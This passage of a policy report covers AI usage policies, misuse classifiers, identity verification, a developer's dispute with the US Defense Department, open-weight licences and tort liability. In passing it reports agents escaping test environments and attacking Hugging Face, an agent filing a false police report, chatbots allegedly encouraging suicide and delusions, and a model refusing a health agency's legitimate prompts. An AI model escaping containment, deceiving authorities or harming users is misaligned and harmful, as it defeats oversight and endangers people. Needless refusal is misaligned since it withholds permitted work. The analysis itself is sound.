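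The main drawback of relying on stated purpose is that the regulated company writes the statement that determines which rules apply to it. This matters more when the company can sell its product for a use without advertising that use. A firm with a dedicated hiring tool would lose its customers if it described the tool as a spreadsheet aid, so its stated purpose is likely to be honest. The developer of a general assistant does not need to mention hiring, because recruiters already know that the assistant can read a CV. Unless it enforces its terms, the developer can exclude hiring in every document and lose little revenue, because recruiters who ignore the exclusion will keep subscribing.

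Risk can also change while every stated purpose stays the same. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean. The second system's alarms may then become less reliable, even though both systems are still doing what their providers said they were for.

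A general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare, and the laws treat this in opposite ways. Under the Commission's draft, a developer that offers its assistant for almost any use is taken to intend the high-risk uses too, whereas that breadth is a defence under the sole-intent clauses in Texas. A developer selling one assistant in Dublin and Dallas could therefore owe the full set of high-risk duties in Dublin, once they apply, but escape the Texas clauses.

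## Can usage policies hold users to permitted purposes?

A developer that rules out hiring or triage in its terms is also setting a rule for its customers. Users accept the usage policy as part of a contract when they use the product, and the developer can cut off anyone who breaks it. The developer writes the policy, interprets it and can change it without asking a regulator. Whether the policy's restrictions apply depends mostly on what the user does or wants to do.

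### What four developers forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, has three parts. The first bans everyone from some uses, including designing weapons, breaking into computers, spreading disinformation and tracking people without their consent. The second allows certain high-risk uses with conditions. The third adds product-specific rules, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

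The second part works much like a law on deployment context. It lists eleven areas, including employment, credit and housing, and names ranking job candidates and setting triage priority. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. If the programming assistant from the first section ran on Claude, the hospital would have to meet both requirements today. The EU's duties for triage start in December 2027, and Colorado's law largely exempts hospitals. Anthropic's requirements might not have applied to the hospital a year ago, because the company's 2025 revision limited them to consumer-facing outputs, according to Neowin.

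OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly require human review before a system automates high-stakes actions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and has no separate clause on weapons or military use. The licence on the page for *Kimi-K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains only one rule about conduct, which is to obey applicable law.

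| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No design, production or targeting software | No development, procurement or use | No separate clause, but no help with violence, terrorism or crime | Obey the law |
| Ranking job applicants | A qualified person reviews the result, and applicants learn that AI was used | Human review | Human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights | Obey the law |
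| Political campaigning | No deception | Banned | No misleading claims meant to deceive | Obey the law |
| Training other models on outputs | Only with permission | Banned for rival models unless a contract allows it | Not mentioned | Not restricted |
| Exceptions | Verified users and some government contracts | Approved partners, case by case | Education, science, art or substantial public benefit | None needed |

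These differences limit what one company's ban can achieve. A political campaign that OpenAI turns away can still use Claude to write its leaflets, as long as the leaflets are honest.

Some of the bans also protect the developer's business. OpenAI explains its ban on training rival models by saying that a model trained on its outputs can gain capabilities without the safeguards. That danger is real, but the ban covers models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's own whether or not they are dangerous, so competition probably explains at least part of it.

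### From approving applications to monitoring them

OpenAI once checked its customers' purposes in advance. Until October 2022, according to its changelog, developers who built applications on its models had to wait for approval. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register and said it would monitor for violations instead. ChatGPT came out the same month, and no company could have reviewed every purpose people used it for.

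OpenAI has since brought back advance approval for a few customers. Under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, national security, law enforcement and intelligence users need its approval, as do companies that pass on direct access to its models. OpenAI can also make exceptions to its bans for particular partners, after considering who the partner is, the proposed use, and the safeguards and commitments the partner offers. Each exception covers only that partner and use.

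### How a developer enforces its terms

Enforcement begins in training, when the developer teaches the model to refuse some requests. The model usually has to judge a request from the conversation alone, so it can refuse people with good reasons for asking. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

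The next layer is a set of automated classifiers, which have to find a few malicious requests among many innocent ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but also flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of the flagged requests would be malicious.

A developer that banned every flagged user would therefore lose many honest customers. Anthropic's policy accordingly says that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Blocking one answer does little harm to an honest user, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

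Evidence of a user's purpose usually comes from reviewing their account, because a series of requests can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single one. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Users can hinder this kind of review by splitting a job between several accounts, which Anthropic's policy forbids.

If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI lets users appeal penalties. Such penalties do the most harm to customers who have built their work around a model, such as a hospital whose staff rely on it. A criminal may only have to open another account or switch to another company. Anthropic forbids users to return under a new account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. Both companies also report any child sexual abuse material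 they find to outside authorities.

Developers also publish threat reports on misuse they have caught, and these can lead to policy changes. Neowin notes that Anthropic's 2025 revision followed a report that had flagged malware creation and cyberattacks. Threat reports are good evidence that developers catch some users who break the rules, but they cannot show how many they miss.

### Turning a ban on hacking into a working rule

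Anthropic forbids users from finding or exploiting flaws in a computer system without its owner's authorization. It allows the same work on users' own systems, on other systems with the owner's permission, or within an authorized bug bounty programme. This distinction is sensible and similar to the one in criminal law.

A rule that limits users to permitted purposes is also very hard for software to apply. When someone asks a programming assistant to find a way past a login page, the request reads the same whether or not the site's owner agreed to it. The user can claim to have permission, but an intruder can make the same claim.

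In practice, Anthropic uses the subject of a request as a proxy for the user's purpose. For example, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 trigger on topics related to cybersecurity. They catch many of the requests an attacker would make, but also many that a company would make when testing its own network.

Identity serves as a second proxy for purpose. Through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which have separate eligibility criteria, Anthropic lets users apply for adjusted safeguards in those fields. A sensitive topic therefore triggers a block that verified identity can lift.

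A verified identity is better evidence of a user's purpose than the user's word. A developer can confirm that a security company exists, and the company has contracts and a reputation to lose. But a developer who knows where someone works still does not know what they will use the model for in a given session. Verification also probably favours established organisations over independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

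### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's most restrictive use of this approach. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure so that they could find and fix flaws. The terms limited these partners to a single purpose, cybersecurity, whereas an ordinary usage policy lists what users must not do. Anthropic's ordinary policy still applied to them as well.

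Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because testing had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. The model's system card says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold it. A capability finding therefore had a large effect on who could use the model, even though no formal capability rule required the restriction.

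### One model, two products

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, only vetted Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

The classifiers added to Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and frontier AI development. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers and the app notifies the user. Software using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API instead gets a refusal with a reason by default, but its developer can opt to have the older model answer.

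In Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept handing the work to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so a rule triggered by that model's capability would treat them alike, although a Fable 5 user cannot ordinarily get the help that a Glasswing partner can get from Mythos 5.

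That difference depends on the classifiers working and on nobody stealing the parameters. Anthropic concluded from internal and external attempts that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It was less confident about preventing theft, and thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biological capabilities. Anthropic also prioritized broad coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner, which means more legitimate users get the weaker model.

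A developer might not want to rely on terms alone, because a ban that depends on users' honesty holds back only those who respect it. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and the company reasoned that enforcing this with the classifier for AI development would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

### The dispute with the US Department of Defense

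A powerful customer may be able to demand a product without such controls. The US Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used these models and had no technical means of enforcing its usage limits, which existed only in the contract.

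The limits on the Department's use of Claude were already looser than those for the public. The Department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI-controlled weapons kill without human direction.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

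Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's case was partly about capability. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

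The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military action. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This objection is reasonable, because a commander cannot easily pause an operation to ask whether a company would call it mass surveillance. But it is a reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, and does not show that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

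Two courts have reached opposite results on the Department's designations. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused a procurement law. By then, the Department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

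On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was 2–1, and the majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing, the same two judges had stressed that AI is unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," said Judge Gregory Katsas.

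Before that ruling, the government had argued that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic's win in California therefore did not settle the Washington case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

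Neither ruling requires the Department to accept Anthropic's limits. Even the California court said that the Department may choose any AI supplier. The courts are deciding how far the government can punish a company for keeping its terms, which matters a great deal to other companies deciding whether to keep theirs.

A developer can still refuse to sell, but this restrains the customer only if other suppliers refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's current policy requires national security customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force and to follow its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, but "human judgment" leaves more to interpretation than a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. If the Department had signed Anthropic's terms and then broken them, Anthropic probably wouldn't have found out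 unless someone told it.

### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model has even less control over how people use it. Anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing requests, which takes very little computation, as the section on compute showed. They can also run it without the developer's classifiers and without an account that the developer could review or suspend, and the developer cannot delete their copy. The developer can still sue, but it would have to learn of the misuse, identify the person and think the case worth bringing.

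Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Four days earlier, according to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of the model. Forkast reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking, even though no one had yet modified the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

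The K3 licence lets people use, alter and sell the model "without restriction", subject to a few conditions. One condition is that they obey the law, but this does little to deter someone who already risks prison for breaking into a network.

The other conditions are commercial. A business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Willison (2026) notes that the previous licence required only the display of the name.

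These conditions are more likely to work because they apply to companies that Moonshot can find and sue. The newsletter Interconnected reports that American companies are signing the required agreements. It adds that these contracts bring Moonshot further under American law and would give US officials a clear transaction to block if they wanted to restrict Chinese models.

Even prominent companies sometimes ignore a licence. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* describes two cases from March 2026. The company behind the programming tool Cursor released a feature built on an earlier Kimi model without crediting it, and the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3. Both cases came to light, but that is much more likely when a model is used in a public product than when it is used privately.

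A licence could also do more about misuse than Moonshot's does. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run it on their own equipment. Most will use a hosting company, and Willison counted seven offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of its release. Hosting companies can keep account records, payment details and logs, and can run classifiers. A licence could require them to enforce the developer's usage policy, which would restore some control over most users.

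Moonshot's public licence does not require this. The company could add it to its separate agreements, but small hosts would still fall below the revenue threshold. A criminal group with enough money could avoid hosting companies' policies by renting chips and running its own copy.

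## How does liability law weigh design, use and intent?

A usage policy is a contract with the user, so it does not bind a patient whom a hospital ranked wrongly or a company whose network a criminal broke into with a model's help. They can sue under tort law, which lets courts order compensation for wrongs that injure others. US tort law is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, although bills in Congress would create a federal duty of care for AI developers.

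A court hearing a tort case examines a particular injury after it has happened, and tort law has no equivalent of a compute threshold. The court can consider what the model could do, how people used it and what those involved intended. The weight it gives each factor depends on the legal doctrine the victim relies on.

### The price of a safeguard

To prove negligence, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen.

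Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the developer of the programming assistant could spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that stops people from using it to attack power grids. Without the safeguard, the yearly chance of an attack that does $5 billion of damage is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is

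0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million

This is more than the safeguard costs, so omitting it is careless if the harm was foreseeable. The calculation assumes the safeguard always works. One that stopped only a third of the attacks would save about $1.7 million a year, so the developer could reasonably omit it.

Juries rarely see figures this neat. The probability is the least reliable of them, because nobody can estimate it well for a disaster that has never happened. The answer reverses if the probability is below 1 in 2,500, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the true risk is above or below that figure.

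Capability matters a great deal in negligence because it affects the probability and size of the loss. Deployment context also matters a great deal, since an assistant available only to ten vetted customers is less dangerous than the same assistant open to everyone. The developer's intentions matter much less, because people who mean well can still be careless.

### Does the law punish testing?

Suppose the developer thinks, before testing its model, that there is a 10% chance the model can carry out such an attack. If it can, the yearly chance of the $5 billion harm is 1 in 1,000, and if it can't, the chance is zero. The overall yearly chance is then 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss is $500,000, so it seems reasonable to skip the $2 million safeguard.

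Once a test shows that the model can do it, the expected loss rises to $5 million and the same omission becomes careless. If the developer publishes the result, a victim's lawyer can quote it, and rivals with similar models will find it harder to claim they could not have foreseen the danger.

A developer might conclude that it is legally safer not to test for dangers, partly because a report showing that the company knew of one can support punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim. American courts generally don't let a victim use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs. No comparable general rule excludes tests done before the accident.

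The usual reply is that negligence covers what a developer should have known as well as what it knew. The formula also applies to the test itself. The test has a 10% chance of showing that a $2 million safeguard would avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so it is worth 10% of the $3 million saved, or $300,000. A developer that refuses to spend $100,000 on the test is therefore careless too. One that runs the test and adds the safeguard has good evidence that it took care.

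This reply is right in principle, but a plaintiff can more easily show a jury a report from the company's files than prove what a missing test would have found. Companies therefore do have an incentive to avoid testing, though it should weaken as testing becomes normal, because courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

Victims can also sue over the product itself under strict liability, where a maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. To decide whether a design is defective, American courts commonly consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. The alternative-design test repeats much of the negligence calculation but applies it to the product instead of the company's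 conduct. For the programming assistant, the alternative might be a version that checks who owns a network before it looks for a way in.

Courts decide product liability cases on a product's design and foreseeable use. A dangerous capability is not a defect by itself, so a knife is not defective just because it is sharp. The manufacturer's stated purpose does not settle the matter either. Carmakers do not intend their cars to crash, but courts have long expected them to design cars that protect occupants in a crash.

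A developer may argue that its chatbot is not a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and strict product liability does not normally apply to services. If a court agreed, victims would have to prove negligence.

Makers must also warn users about dangers that the makers know or should know about and that users would not recognise themselves. Whether a warning would have helped depends mostly on context. A nurse may stop using an assistant for triage after reading that it has never been tested for that, but a warning that it can break into networks would confirm to an intruder that it suits his purpose. The patient and the network's owner, who are the ones at risk, will not see the warning.

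### When somebody else commits the crime

Courts traditionally held only the criminal liable for a deliberate crime, even if someone else's carelessness made the crime possible. They now make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock on an apartment building's front door can be liable when a burglar walks in. The burglar's intent does not excuse the landlord, whose liability depends on what the landlord could foresee in that building.

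A developer that tests whether its model helps criminals will struggle to argue that it could not foresee criminal use. But foreseeing a crime does not always create a duty to prevent it. American courts usually require a special relationship before they make one person responsible for controlling or warning about another. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court found such a relationship between therapists and their patients, and held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens.

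A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

An AI company's legal position is weaker once somebody has complained about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand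 over the man's chat logs. The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief in conspiracies against him. Both estates are suing OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg accepted its terms, but Adams was not the user. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss one of the suits while the other continued in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on procedure, not on whether ChatGPT was defective.

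### Sony, Grokster and the maker's intent

Intent matters most when a victim claims that the maker took part in the user's wrongdoing. The best-known American cases concern copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony, which made the Betamax video recorder, because viewers used it to copy broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Many viewers recorded programmes only to watch them later, which the Court considered lawful.

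*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the companies that distributed it, because they had done so with the aim of promoting infringement. As evidence of that aim, the Court cited their efforts to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost its own copyright case, their failure to build a filter, and their advertising income, which rose as people shared more. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

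In March 2026 the Court took a similarly narrow view in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Court held that this knowledge alone did not make Cox liable, because Cox had neither encouraged the infringement nor offered a service tailored to it.

The programming assistant easily has enough lawful uses to satisfy *Sony*. Its developer would risk liability under *Grokster* if it advertised on criminal forums that the assistant would break into any network without asking questions. Most developers of general-purpose AI don't promote unlawful uses, so a rule based only on inducement would rarely make them liable.

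However, these cases do not protect a developer that was itself careless. A carmaker is liable for defective brakes even though nearly all driving is lawful. Someone injured by an AI product can therefore sue for negligence or defective design without proving that the developer intended harm.

### The chatbot deaths

The leading American AI cases concern people who died or became ill after long conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether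 the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had misused the product. OpenAI's terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

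OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weak on whether the harm was foreseeable, since a company that forbids a use presumably expects some people to try it. The family also alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI had evidence about this user that no pre-release test could have provided. ChatGPT's referrals to help are a better defence, because they bear on whether OpenAI took reasonable care and whether ChatGPT caused the death.

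A company's terms also help it only if the user agreed to them. A federal judge in California refused to enforce a clause in the terms for Grok, xAI's chatbot, because the sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The clause only governed where users could sue, but users could make the same objection to other clauses.

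No court has yet ruled on OpenAI's defence in the Raine case. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with other California suits so that one judge can manage them. There were 12 suits in February. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

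The claims against OpenAI cover most of the doctrines above. The plaintiffs' motion, as presented in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior* (2026), describes eight of the suits. Five concern deaths, and four rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. According to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. These complaints concern how the product behaves in ordinary conversation, a problem that dangerous-capability evaluations for weapons or hacking would not have detected.

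Verdicts against social media companies suggest that some juries will accept such claims. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prominent platforms were found liable in New Mexico and California state courts for harm to minors. But OpenAI can argue that a chatbot that repeatedly tells a user to seek help is different from a feed designed to keep children watching.

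State attorneys general are relying more on what OpenAI has said about its products. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A developer's statements can therefore create liability, much as its brochure can bring a product into the EU's high-risk class.

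### Attacks with no criminal user

Iowa's suit also has a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the breach of the Australian health portal, a false report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police, and the July attack on Hugging Face, when hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's test environments.

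The groups want a court order to stop the companies' allegedly unlawful practices and are not asking for compensation. The suit is only weeks old. California's unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for advocacy groups to show.

Someone whose computers the agents damaged would have a more conventional case. No customer misused a product, so the developer could not blame a third party's crime. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The dispute would mostly be about whether the developer contained its agents carefully enough, and its past test results would be important evidence.

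### The new EU directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and any ability it has to learn after release. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. Such misuse can help to show that a product was defective, although it cannot by itself make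 a system high-risk under the AI Act.

The table compares the directive with the usual position in American states, which varies.

| | United States | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| Terms that limit the maker's liability | May bind users who accepted them | No effect against the injured person |
| Crime by a third party | Can end the maker's liability if it was unforeseeable | Does not reduce liability if a defect also caused the damage |
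| Proof of a defect | Usually the victim's task | The victim's task, but courts can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult |
| Changes after sale | Rules vary | The maker remains liable for defects from updates, or from missing safety updates, within its control |

The directive also partly addresses the worry about testing. A maker can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The standard is general knowledge rather than the developer's own, so a developer cannot gain the defence by keeping itself ignorant.

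The directive's main gap is that only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used even partly for work. A patient harmed by the programming assistant's ranking could claim, but a job applicant rejected by a biased tool could not, nor could a company that lost millions in the break-in. The applicant and the company would need other laws, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that might have helped them.

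### Trading liability for certification

Some critics think tort law is the wrong way to deal with misuse of the most advanced models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect developers from tort suits over misuse by others if they meet higher safety standards. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would set standards and audit its developers once a year.

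A certified developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable under other laws, such as consumer protection law, and for harm from its own use of a model, so the scheme would not protect it if an agent escaped from a test. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

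He argues that AI is a foundation for other activity, like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made calls. He also thinks foreseeability doesn't work as a test for a technology as general as intelligence, since almost any harm people can do with it is foreseeable. Under ordinary tort law, juries without technical expertise would set the first safety standards, and victims would receive only about half of the money paid out.

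The point about juries is good, because one bad verdict could influence development for years. The comparison with the telephone is weaker, because a phone line carries the fraudster's own words, whereas a model can write the fraudulent message for him and could be designed to refuse. The argument from foreseeability is also incomplete, because a developer that foresaw a harm is negligent only if it also failed to take a precaution that was worth the cost.

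The safe harbour would remove liability for ordinary carelessness. In the earlier example, a certified developer could omit the $2 million safeguard without fear of a misuse suit, unless its certifier required the safeguard or a court considered the omission grossly negligent. Precautions would then depend largely on the certifiers, which would compete for developers' business. A certifier that lost its licence would lose future income but would not have to pay for the harm. It would have a stronger reason to be strict if it had to post a large bond that it would forfeit for negligence.

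Ball offers softer versions, in which the protection could end above a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million, or certification could create a presumption of reasonable care that victims could try to rebut. The presumption seems better for the public because developers would still gain from meeting the standards, and a victim could still win by proving that a certified developer had left out an obvious safeguard.

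### Losses larger than the company

Whatever the doctrine, a victim can collect only what the defendant and its insurers can pay. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has $1 billion in assets and no insurance. An attack that does $5 billion of damage would bankrupt it, but it cannot lose more than it has. Its own expected loss is

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

which is less than the $2 million safeguard. The safeguard is still worth buying for society, but the threat of damages no longer makes it worth buying for the company. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of it that the developer has a financial reason to consider.

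Even the richest developers face this problem with catastrophes. No payment can compensate the dead, but American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that figure, 100,000 deaths would amount to $1.3 trillion, more than all but a few companies are worth.

Insurance could help, because an insurer has its own money at stake and can demand precautions before harm occurs. But EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses and fear the costs could be very high. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund notes that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not even fully cover the company's $1.5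 billion copyright settlement.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The model is the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance for nuclear accidents with an industry fund and a cap on liability. The backstop would get money to victims, but it would also move part of the cost of carelessness from developers to taxpayers. CSIS pairs it with licensed independent verifiers, who would have to replace some of the pressure to be careful that developers would no longer face from the threat of damages.

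In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages when they cause a modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. If an agent escaped a test and did $1 million of damage, its developer might then owe far more, to reflect the chance that the agent could have done much worse. Courts would have to change their practice, because they usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and keep them within a small multiple of the actual harm. They would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, which developers and their critics cannot agree on beforehand.

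## Which approach does deliberate misuse defeat first?

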